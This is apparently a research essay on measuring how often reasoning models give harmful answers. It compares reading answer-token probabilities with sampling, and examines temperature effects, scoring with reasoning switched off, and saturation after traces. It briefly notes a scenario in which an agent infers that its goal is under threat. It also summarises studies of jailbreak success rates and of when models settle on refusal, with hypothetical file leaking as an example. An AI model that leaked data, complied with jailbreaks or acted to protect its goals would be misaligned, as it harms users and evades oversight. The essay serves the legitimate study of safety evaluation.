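When only one string is acceptable (N = 1), reading its probability has no variance. With 20 acceptable strings and q = 0.5, the worst-case variance is 4.75 for reading and 0.25 for sampling. The worst case for reading occurs when the model always uses the same one of the 20 wordings, so the estimate is 10 if the evaluator picks that wording and 0 otherwise. Sampling has the lower worst-case variance whenever q is above 1/N. M is therefore best suited to single-letter answers, and R to free-text answers.

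### Averaging logs or logits

Since log-probabilities are the usual raw data, it is tempting to average them across traces and exponentiate the result. This gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, whereas the marginal is the arithmetic mean. For the example with two kinds of trace,

exp(0.9 × ln 0.001 + 0.1 × ln 0.99) ≈ 0.002

which is about one-fiftieth of the propensity. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives about 0.003, if the harmful answer and the refusal are the only two options. This is the geometric mean again, except that the softmax rescales the two options' geometric means so that they sum to 1.

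| | Nine traces in ten give 0.001, one gives 0.99 | Every trace gives 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (average probability) | 0.0999 | 0.10 |
| Average log-probability, exponentiated | 0.0020 | 0.10 |
| Average logits, then softmax | 0.0032 | 0.10 |
| Variance of one sampled answer | 0.0899 | 0.0900 |
| Variance of one trace-conditional probability | 0.0880 | 0 |
| Share of variance removed by reading probabilities | 2.1% | 100% |

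All three averages agree when every trace gives the same probability, so testing on such a prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake. When the traces differ, the geometric mean is very sensitive to changes in small probabilities that hardly affect behaviour. If the nine low traces gave a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the marginal would fall only from 0.0999 to 0.0990, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.002 to about 8 in a billion.

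Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the average log-probability for training, where its bias is less of a problem. They want to increase the log of the marginal, but can't get an unbiased estimate of its gradient from samples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs is never greater than the log of the average, so they increase this lower bound instead. The two are equal if the correct answer has the same probability after every trace, which they consider unlikely in practice.

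They also use a tighter bound, which averages the probabilities of several traces before taking the log. This bound approaches the log of the marginal as the number of traces grows, but it can be far off for small batches. In the worked example, with ten traces per batch, the log of the batch average has an expected value of about −3.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.025. An evaluator who runs several batches should therefore average their probabilities and take a log only at the end, if at all.

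Averaging logits also has a legitimate use in combining several traces into one answer. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ThinkMerge. The model first writes K separate traces. For each token of the answer, ThinkMerge then averages the logits across the traces, applies the softmax, picks a token, and adds it to all K contexts. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this improved the success rate by 8.28% for DeepCoder-14B-Preview and 7.58% for Qwen3-8B.

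Averaging helps here because the result has to be a single coherent answer. A majority vote works for a number or a letter, but two working programs are rarely identical, and a program spliced together from different solutions might not run. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities from the different traces, taking a root, and renormalising. A token that is very unlikely after some of the traces therefore tends to end up less probable than one that is reasonably likely after all of them.

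The same effect is a serious flaw when measuring propensity, because it suppresses the minority of traces that produce the harmful answers. It can also overstate a common behaviour. If the harmful answer had a probability of 0.999 after nine traces in ten and 0.01 after the other, the marginal would be 0.90, but averaging logits would give 0.997.

ThinkMerge is best treated as a separate system with its own propensity. In the original example, if it merged ten traces per answer, it would give the harmful answer about 0.7% of the time. That would be the right figure for someone deploying ThinkMerge, but the same model answering after one trace would give the harmful answer about 10% of the time.

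### How sampling settings change the propensity

Every probability in the marginal depends on the sampling settings, which affect both the traces the model writes and the answer it then draws. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the sampler applies the temperature, keeps the k most likely tokens (top-k), and then narrows these to the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p (top-p). Qwen3's developer recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 for reasoning.

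These settings can have a large effect on the probability of the answer itself, or almost none. Suppose again that the harmful answer has a probability of 0.10 after every trace at temperature 1, and that the only other option is a refusal. A temperature of 0.6 cuts the harmful answer's probability to 0.025. The refusal then has 0.975, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the sampler removes the harmful answer and its probability drops to zero.

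In the example with two kinds of trace, applying the same settings at the answer would turn 0.001 into 0 and 0.99 into 1, leaving the marginal at 0.10. Under saturation, then, the settings matter mostly through their effect on the traces. They apply to every token the model draws, so over thousands of tokens they can make one line of reasoning much more or less common. With a temperature of 0 throughout, the model in principle writes the same trace every time, so the propensity becomes 0 or 1 depending on that one trace, which may not be representative.

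Experiments confirm that the settings can affect reasoning, though not always in the same direction. Across the models that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared, raising the temperature kept more answers in contention and delayed when one prevailed, while accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B whose weights were compressed to 2 bits each. At temperature 0, 28.8% of its responses got stuck in loops. Raising the temperature to 0.6 reduced the looping, shortened the traces and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. Such heavy compression makes looping more likely, so the effect may be smaller in the uncompressed model.

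Harmful behaviour can also depend on temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varied the sampling settings for two safety-trained reasoning models. Attacks generally succeeded more often with a higher temperature, top-p or top-k, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, attacks succeeded much more often when the temperature was above 0.8.

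Temperature may also make little difference within some range. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on the AILuminate prompts stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% up to a temperature of 1.0, then rose to 14.1% at 1.3. This is an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write long traces, so the range could be different for a reasoning model.

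A stable average can also hide changes on individual prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) measured attack success on 160 prompts under different sampling settings. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed, but as the temperature rose, the rates for individual prompts became much more spread out and fewer were indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who checked only the average might conclude that temperature didn't matter, even though some prompts that had seemed safe now occasionally produced harmful answers.

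Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much some models reason before answering, changes the distribution of traces more directly. Luo and Chen compared several ways of shortening Qwen3-32B's traces, though they didn't test an effort setting. On the 2025 AIME, asking the model to be concise cut the average trace by 28% and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Blocking 17 words that often introduce another check, such as "wait" and "however", cut the average trace by 23% but lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 57.8%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems three times, so the 3.3-point gain is only three more correct attempts and could easily be chance, but the 14.4-point loss is statistically significant.

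The two methods shortened the traces by similar amounts, so the difference in accuracy probably depends on which reasoning they removed. The results show that changing how a model reasons can change its answer probabilities considerably, so a propensity measured at low effort may not hold at high effort. They cover only mathematics, however, and don't show how reasoning effort would affect a harmful behaviour.

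A limit on trace length also affects the result. Luo and Chen capped most traces at 32,768 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. With ordinary sampling, 2.4% of runs were unfinished. In a propensity evaluation, an unfinished response is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, so a tighter limit could lower both rates without changing how the model chooses between them.

The trace average M is unbiased only if the traces and the answer probabilities use the same sampling settings. An evaluator might sample traces at temperature 0.6 and then read the answer's probability directly from the softmax, which corresponds to temperature 1 with no truncation. If that probability is 0.10 after every trace, M will be 0.10, but the sampled rate at temperature 0.6 would be about 0.025, or zero with top-p also set to 0.95.

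## Scoring with the reasoning switched off

Evaluators usually fix the first-token score by closing the reasoning trace before the model can write anything in it. The next token is then the start of the answer, so they can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" there. This still takes only one forward pass, but it measures how likely the model is to choose each answer without reasoning. For a model that normally reasons, these probabilities are useful only if they are close to the ones it would have with reasoning.

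### How to force an empty trace

In the default format that *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes, the input ends with the opening think tag. In the no-thinking format, it also contains the closing tag, so only the answer is left to generate. To score a two-label question this way, an evaluator would:

1. Put the question, the two options and an instruction to answer with one letter into the model's chat template.
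2. Open the model's turn and the thinking block, if the template doesn't already do so.
3. Leave the block empty, or insert a sentence claiming that the thinking is finished.
4. Close the block, with the blank lines that the template normally puts around the closing tag.
5. Read the probabilities of both labels at the next token.

The sentence in step 3 is usually "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", which comes from the NoThinking method in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025). *AdaptThink* (2025) drops the sentence and makes the closing tag the first token of the response. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version with only blank lines between the tags. These different contexts can give different probabilities, so an evaluator should report the exact text used.

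After a closed reasoning block, unlike at the start of a trace, "A" or "B" is a natural next token, so the evaluator has a defined position at which to read the answer probabilities. However, this scores the model in a mode that its users may never see. The score measures the model as deployed if the developer runs it with reasoning off, as Qwen3 allows, but is otherwise only a proxy.

### Models that reason anyway

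Closing the block doesn't always stop the reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, inserted the "finished thinking" sentence and counted how often three models started reasoning again in the answer, for example by checking their own work. The table gives the share of responses that did so on three sets of maths problems, from easiest to hardest.

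| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6% | 51% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B | 26% | 76% | 93% |

Even with the reasoning switched off, answers can be as long as ordinary reasoning traces. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 13,933 tokens on the 2025 AIME with an inserted block, compared with 11,155 when it reasoned normally. In such long answers, the scored position holds the first word of a worked solution instead of the answer, so the first-token score has the same problem as before.

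With thinking switched off, models are less likely to write out their reasoning anyway on two-label questions than on maths problems. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, turned thinking off, or down to its minimum, in six models. On yes/no questions, most of the models gave only the answer 80% to 100% of the time. On multiple-choice questions the rate ranged from almost zero to 95%, and on open-ended maths it was close to zero for all six. The rate also varied by subject on MMLU, where the questions have four lettered options. Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to 95.5% of humanities questions but 36.4% of science and maths questions.

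An evaluator can further discourage reasoning by adding an instruction or by starting the answer for the model. Telling the models to answer "directly without any reasoning" cut the share of multiple-choice responses with visible reasoning from 46% to 5%. Starting the answer with "The answer is" and an open answer box constrains the output more, since the label should come next. But for the four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way, average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 78% with thinking off to 73% with the instruction and 60% with the answer started for them. Even on yes/no questions, starting the answer lowered accuracy by 9 points. Some of this loss may be a formatting problem, because models sometimes left the box empty or reasoned inside it. Still, starting the answer, which gives the most control over where the label appears, also seems to change the models' answers the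 most.

The same forward pass can give some warning that the model will reason again despite the empty block. Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the inserted sentence, which is the inverse of the geometric mean probability of its tokens. The perplexity was 19% to 42% higher, depending on the model, when the model went on to reason again. Together with p_A + p_B, it could help an evaluator find the prompts on which the empty block isn't working.

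### What the first token after an empty block reveals

The next-token probabilities right after an empty thinking block carry information about the response. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, wanted to save compute by recognising refusals and pleasantries before the model wrote them. They built a set of about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests, thank-you messages, greetings, and everything else. For two reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, they inserted an empty thinking block and recorded the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens. A classifier then gave each chat the most common class among the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities. It was 99.8% accurate for both models.

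That is nearly perfect, but the task is easier than predicting behaviour because the labels describe the prompts. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat "refusal" if it ended in a harmful request, mostly taken or adapted from the AdvBench dataset, and didn't check whether the model would refuse after reasoning. On AdvBench, a harmful request usually does lead to refusal. In separate tests with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B complied with only 12% of AdvBench prompts but 86% of WildJailbreak prompts, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. A classifier that recognised harmful requests would therefore seem to predict refusal very well on AdvBench and very poorly on WildJailbreak.

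The classifier also compares whole distributions, which may differ in the probabilities of "I", "Sorry", "You" and hundreds of other tokens. An answer-token score uses two probabilities and no training examples.

### How early a model settles on refusing

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* provides the best evidence that the reasoning may not matter much. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested whether thinking helps models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. They ran Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones that look suspicious. Four classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

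First, they trained a probe to predict the final outcome from the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace, using one response per prompt and a larger benign set. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network computes at a token before converting it into probabilities for the next token. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt that ended in refusal above a random one that ended in compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar probe given only the text of the first token scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The signal was weak through most of the user's prompt and rose sharply near its end, which means much of it is present before the model writes anything.

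Second, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final responses after each cut and measured how much they disagreed:

Continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the eight responses that refused. The measure is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Even after 20% of the trace, it was below 0.2 for every model, roughly the value for a 95% to 5% split.

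They also looked at sentences where the trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one such switch. The researchers sampled 100 responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it, and 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

Third, they generated 32 responses per prompt with thinking off and 32 with it on, and labelled the prompt by the majority outcome in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes.

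### Whether that makes a no-thinking score good enough

None of the three results on its own supports the conclusion that a model's leaning is already present before it reasons, and that an evaluator could therefore just as well measure it with the reasoning switched off.

The probe was applied with thinking on and no empty block, so its result shows that the hidden state at the start of a normal trace predicts that trace's outcome. The result also depends on training. The model computes next-token probabilities from the same hidden state, but its weights serve to predict text, while the probe's weights were learned from thousands of labelled refusals. The near-chance result for the token's text shows that little of the signal reaches the word the model writes. AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a probe could have an AUROC of 0.95 and still estimate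 the propensity at half its true value.

Low continuation variance means that responses from the same partial trace agree with each other, but different traces for the same prompt could still lead to opposite outcomes. If half the traces always led to refusal and half always led to compliance, the continuation variance would be zero even though the overall probability of refusal was 50%. The model also gave its final responses right after the trace was cut off, so their agreement doesn't prove that the outcome would have been the same if the reasoning had continued.

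Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found prompts that split in this way. In one case, they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for help with identity theft and fixed only the first sentence of its reasoning trace. The average compliance score over 15 responses was 0.98 out of 1 when the sentence began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to" do so.

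This fits the finding that refusal is often settled early, but here a randomly sampled sentence settled it. An empty reasoning block removes that sentence, so the no-thinking score can't show how often the model would write each version. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes, so such splits are less common than their examples suggest. On similarly selected prompts, GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually over the trace.

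The stable labels come closest to a direct test, because they compare the two modes on the same prompts. But a prompt counts as refused if at least 17 of its 32 responses are refusals, so prompts with that label can have compliance rates anywhere from 0% to 47%.

The measure can also exaggerate differences. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 50% would get different labels in about half of all pairs of batches, even if nothing changed between them. Some of the flips may therefore be sampling noise. Ri and colleagues also compared refusal rates directly, but they averaged the changes to see whether thinking made the models safer. An evaluator needs to know the size of the change on each prompt, in either direction.

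### Evidence from other models and behaviours

Average refusal rates are the strongest support for scoring a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), turning reasoning on changed the non-compliance rates of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by at most 1.5 percentage points. The way a model refused could change more. Qwen3-32B gave a bare refusal in 18.3% of cases without reasoning and 8.9% with it, and it explained its ethical objections more often when it reasoned. For someone who only needs the overall refusal rate on that set of prompts, running the models without reasoning would have been fine.

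By contrast, R1 models in *SafeChain* (2025) gave their safest responses with an empty thinking block and their least safe ones with their default long reasoning. A no-thinking score would have made these models look safer than they were in normal use. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction, because thinking shifted Ri and colleagues' four models in different directions.

Other behaviours depend on the mode to different degrees. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested whether models could persuade other models to change their positions, and found that models with thinking on were markedly harder to persuade. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how a source's presentation affects its influence on a model. In both modes, specious numbers swayed all four models about as much as plausible ones, so a researcher could have discovered this weakness with thinking off. The wider effect of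 presentation was similar in both modes for three Claude models, but about twice as large with thinking on for Qwen3-32B (0.24 compared with 0.11).

The gap is likely to be widest when the answer depends on working something out. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, switching off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, but from 47.5% to 19.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A request for stolen card details is recognisable from its wording, so a model may be ready to refuse by the end of the prompt. But an agent that must infer from several messages that its goal is under threat may not notice the conflict without reasoning. Its no-thinking score could then be low because it misunderstood the situation, and would be little evidence of what it would do once it understood.

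*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* reports that NoThinking matched or beat normal reasoning as the number of attempts grew. This doesn't contradict the point above, because the paper measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, while propensity is about single attempts. A model that is right 30% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time both have a pass@20 above 99.9%, even though the second is twice as likely to be right on a single attempt.

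### What would justify the substitution

Jaipersaud and Creager validated their answer letters by comparing them with the actions that followed, and the same approach would work here. An evaluator would compute the no-thinking score for each prompt in a sample and compare it with the sampled rate when the same model reasons under its deployment settings. The two don't have to be equal. If a curve fitted on some of the prompts accurately predicts the sampled rates on the others, the evaluator can use it to convert no-thinking scores into propensities for similar prompts.

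The sample needs plenty of prompts that the model answers differently from run to run. If nearly all the rates are close to 0 or 1, almost any score will appear to work. The sample should also include the hard trade-offs and calculations that the evaluation is meant to cover, because agreement on obvious refusals wouldn't carry over to them.

How close the match has to be depends on the decision. An error of 1.5 percentage points hardly matters for a refusal rate of 80%, but it would make a harmful-action rate of 1% look like 2.5%. A match between averages would justify using the score only to estimate averages, since errors on individual prompts can cancel out. The evaluator would also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, behaviour or reasoning-effort setting.

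If the scores rank prompts correctly but get the rates wrong, an evaluator can still use them to decide which prompts to sample most often with reasoning on.

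## Scoring the answer after the reasoning has been sampled

An evaluator can also leave the reasoning on, let the model finish a trace, and then read the probabilities of the possible answers. The answer labels are natural next tokens at that point, and the model has reasoned as it would in normal use. But these probabilities are conditional on that one trace, and they are often so close to 0 or 1 that the evaluator learns little more than which answer the trace reached.

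### The procedure

To score a two-label question this way, an evaluator would:

1. Sample a complete trace on the prompt, with the same temperature and other settings as in deployment.
2. Close the trace with the model's end-of-thinking marker and the blank lines that normally follow it.
3. Append the answer format up to the point where the label belongs.
4. Read the probability of each candidate answer there, multiplying the token probabilities if an answer has several tokens.
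5. Repeat with new traces and average each answer's probability, which gives the estimator M.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) built sequences of this kind to find out when models settle on an answer. For maths and multiple-choice questions, they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box.

Appending a format such as "the final answer is" rules out other kinds of response, as a forced choice does. Suppose that after some trace the model would open its reply with an objection 30% of the time. With the format appended, "A" and "B" will have nearly all the probability, so the sum p_A + p_B no longer reflects how often the model would have objected.

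Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, let the model write its whole response and then look for the answer in it. They ask the model to put its answer between two tags, and they search for six tokenised versions of each tag because a tag can merge with the text next to it. To get the probability of an answer the model didn't choose, an evaluator can put that answer in the same position and run the model over the text again.

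Step 4 uses the whole answer because different answers can share a first token. For example, 12 and 18 start with the same token if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Scalena and colleagues read only the first token, so they discarded any trace in which a different answer shared it. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it could bias a propensity estimate if the discarded traces tend to end in a particular answer.

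Sampling the trace takes almost all of the compute. After a 5,000-token trace, the model needs only a few more tokens to give its answer, so sampling a trace and scoring the answer takes about as much compute as sampling a complete response. Scoring therefore saves little compute, which was its main advantage, and under saturation it hardly reduces the variance either.

### Why the score saturates

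A reasoning trace often ends with its conclusion. If the last line is "so I should decline, which is option B", the answer token only has to repeat the letter, and "B" gets a probability near 1 however close the decision was. A trace that lists several reasons to decline and none to go ahead also makes "B" easy to predict, even if the letter never appears in it.

Scalena and colleagues traced how this happens in three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on maths, logic and science problems. They cut each trace after every sentence, ended the reasoning there, and recorded the probability of the most likely first answer token. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most of these probabilities were close to either the value before any reasoning or the value after the full trace. A single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. Across 3,119 traces, the largest increase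 was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The jump often came well before the trace ended. For Gemma it came after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. From then on, confidence stayed closer to its final level than to its starting level in every analysed trace, even though the models often went on to question and recheck their answers.

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model answered incorrectly without reasoning and where reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by at least 0.5. Every trace therefore had to contain a large rise, so we can't tell from these results how common such rises are. The selection doesn't explain why the rise was sudden, though, since the probability could have risen gradually over many sentences.

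In another test on AIME 2025, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The setup made the answer more likely to survive changes to the later text, because the earlier reasoning was still intact, while the other condition had no later text that might have corrected the errors. The later text still had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

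Saturation also affects questions that have no single correct answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked models to judge the quality of written responses, either directly or after a brief explanation. They measured the spread of the probabilities over possible judgments as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. When models compared two responses from the RewardBench dataset, explaining first cut the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o and from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced the spread in all 12 reported combinations of model, judging format and dataset.

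Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model committing to one line of reasoning. The lost spread had been useful, since judging directly, without an explanation, was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons when the judge gave numerical scores and the researchers took the mean of the distribution. The model always picked its most likely token when writing the explanation, so repeated runs would in principle have produced the same text, and averaging over them couldn't have recovered the spread. The explanations were short and came from models that don't normally write long traces, which suggests that even a little reasoning can narrow the distribution.

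### Higher accuracy, less informative probabilities

Welch and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how saturation affects the usefulness of answer probabilities. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one comparison, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, while the Thinking version wrote a reasoning trace first. For each question, they computed the sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities in the model's answer. They also sampled ten responses per question and measured agreement, the share of responses that gave the most common answer.

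Their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and we reject the 20 with the lowest confidence. A perfect ranking would remove all 20 errors, while a random one would remove about 4. Plotting the error rate for every possible number of rejections gives a curve. The ratio is the area between the score's curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random curve. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one worse than random. It depends little on overall accuracy, so it can fall even as a model gets more questions right.

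The table shows the change from the Instruct version to the Thinking version. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images, OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge, MMMU-Pro has expert-level questions, and Oxford-IIIT Pet tests whether a model can identify an animal's breed.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Rejection ratio, sequence probability | Rejection ratio, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
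| MathVista | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.223 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model answered many more questions correctly, but its sequence probabilities were hardly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement between samples became much more informative in the same comparison. But agreement isn't always a good measure, since its ratio fell by more than half on the pet photographs, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

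MMMU-Pro is the main exception, with the ratio for sequence probability falling only from 0.450 to 0.357. Another measure, based on the average log-probability of the ten sampled answers, improved from 0.447 to 0.556 and did better than agreement. This dataset had the longest traces, averaging about 1,900 tokens, and the Thinking model got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Perhaps more of its traces ended without a clear conclusion, which would have left the answer probabilities less saturated, but the results don't establish this.

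The Instruct and Thinking versions differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so Welch and colleagues also prompted the Instruct version to reason step by step. On MathVista, this raised accuracy to 70.4%, lowered the ratio for sequence probability to 0.219, and raised the ratio for agreement to 0.684. Sequence probability also lost some of its ranking ability on all four datasets when they prompted three other models to reason. The size of the loss varied widely. On MathVista, the ratio fell from 0.747 to 0.153 for InternVL3-9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.202 for Gemma3-4B.

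### Masking the answer in the trace

If answer probabilities are high because the trace already contains the answer, then removing the answer from the trace should make them more informative. Welch and colleagues tested this on OK-VQA with the prompted Instruct model. They took the 3,900 questions whose traces mentioned the model's final answer, masked every exact mention, and rescored the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

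Masking the answer raised the ratio for sequence probability from 0.141 to 0.475, compared with 0.210 for random masking and 0.498 for answering directly. Removing the explicit mentions of the answer closed about 94% of the gap between reasoning and answering directly. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't have contributed to the improvement.

Masking was much less effective on MathVista. It raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, about a fifth of the way to the 0.522 for direct answers. Random masking lowered the ratio to −0.032, probably because it damaged steps of the calculation. A maths trace can imply its result without stating it. If the last visible step is "12 + 6 =", masking "18" doesn't make the answer harder to predict.

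Other results fit the same explanation. In prompted reasoning on MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate over the trace whether that answer was right or wrong. Answers that were mentioned more often also tended to have higher confidence, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain the high confidence, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence.

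In a small experiment on 200 MathVista questions, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason and answer again several times in the same conversation. By the second round, the answer's log-probability had risen to almost 0, or a probability of almost 1. Repeated answers in one conversation are therefore not independent samples, so an evaluator measuring how a model's answers vary should start each run from the original prompt.

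Masking helps to explain saturation, but it isn't a way to recover the propensity, because the model didn't write the masked traces.

### From correctness to propensity

Welch and colleagues studied whether probabilities predict correct answers, not how often a model would choose a given answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a probability near 1 accurately estimates its propensity to give that answer but greatly overestimates its chance of being right. This would count as a failure under the rejection ratio, so a low ratio alone is not evidence against using the score to measure propensity.

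On MathVista, agreement between ten samples ranked the questions far better than the sequence probability did, at 0.767 compared with 0.011. If every trace on a question gave the same answer probabilities, agreement should rank the questions no better than the sequence probability, because it would be a noisier version of information already available after one trace. The most likely explanation is that different traces on the same question led to different answers, and that the probability after a single trace didn't reflect this. This is an inference from a study of image questions, but the same logic applies to any behaviour determined during a model's reasoning.

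*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) shows that traces on one prompt can reach different answers. Mallappa sampled 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. On 31 of 200 MATH-500 problems and 96 of 300 GSM8K problems, the responses that reached an answer included both right and wrong ones.

A saturated score can be an accurate trace-conditional probability and still be nearly useless as an estimate of the marginal. Suppose the probability of leaking a file after a sampled trace is 0.0001 for one model and 0.01 for another. If one trace in ten makes leaking nearly certain for both models, their overall probabilities of leaking are about 0.10 and 0.11. The hundredfold difference between the scores comes from harmless traces and has almost no bearing on how often either model leaks. Under full saturation, a score carries the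 same information as one sampled answer.

Averaging over traces fixes this only if the evaluator scores the same answer every time. Welch and colleagues point out that some measures instead average the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave on each run, and these averages can be high even when the runs disagree. If nine traces in ten give refusing a probability of 0.999 and the other gives leaking 0.99, the average probability of each trace's preferred answer is 0.998. The model's propensity to leak is the average probability of leaking, which is 0.10.

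Saturated probabilities may still contain some information about correctness. *PiCSAR* (2025) uses the log-probability of the answer, given the prompt and the trace, to help choose among sampled traces. It also finds that accuracy tends to be higher when a larger share of a trace's sentences bring the answer's log-probability to an unusually high level. Log-probabilities preserve differences that are invisible on the probability scale, such as the one between 0.999 and 0.999999. These differences can help an evaluator pick the best of several traces, but they don't show how often the model would write each kind of trace.

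Token probabilities within the trace are another possible source of information. Mallappa tested a popular method that averages the model's token confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest window. The score mostly measured length. Ranking traces from shortest to longest separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence score did on MATH-500 (AUROC 0.715 versus 0.585) and about equally well on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance on either dataset. Larger models may behave differently, but a long trace's average confidence is not a ready-made replacement for a saturated answer score.

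### Why stated confidence can still improve

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, seems at first to contradict this. It compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The models answered questions and then stated their confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of the 36 cases, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

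On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although the two models were about equally accurate. The figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are identical in every column of the main tables, which looks like a copying error. Leaving Qwen3 out doesn't change the conclusion, which still holds in 27 of 30 cases.

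The two findings are compatible because stated confidence and answer-token probability measure different things. Answer-token probability measures how predictable the answer is once the trace has reached it. Stated confidence is text the model generates about how likely the answer is to be correct, and doubts in the trace can affect it. If a trace ends with "probably Cleisthenes, but I'm not certain", the model will almost certainly answer "Cleisthenes", but it could plausibly state a confidence of 60%.

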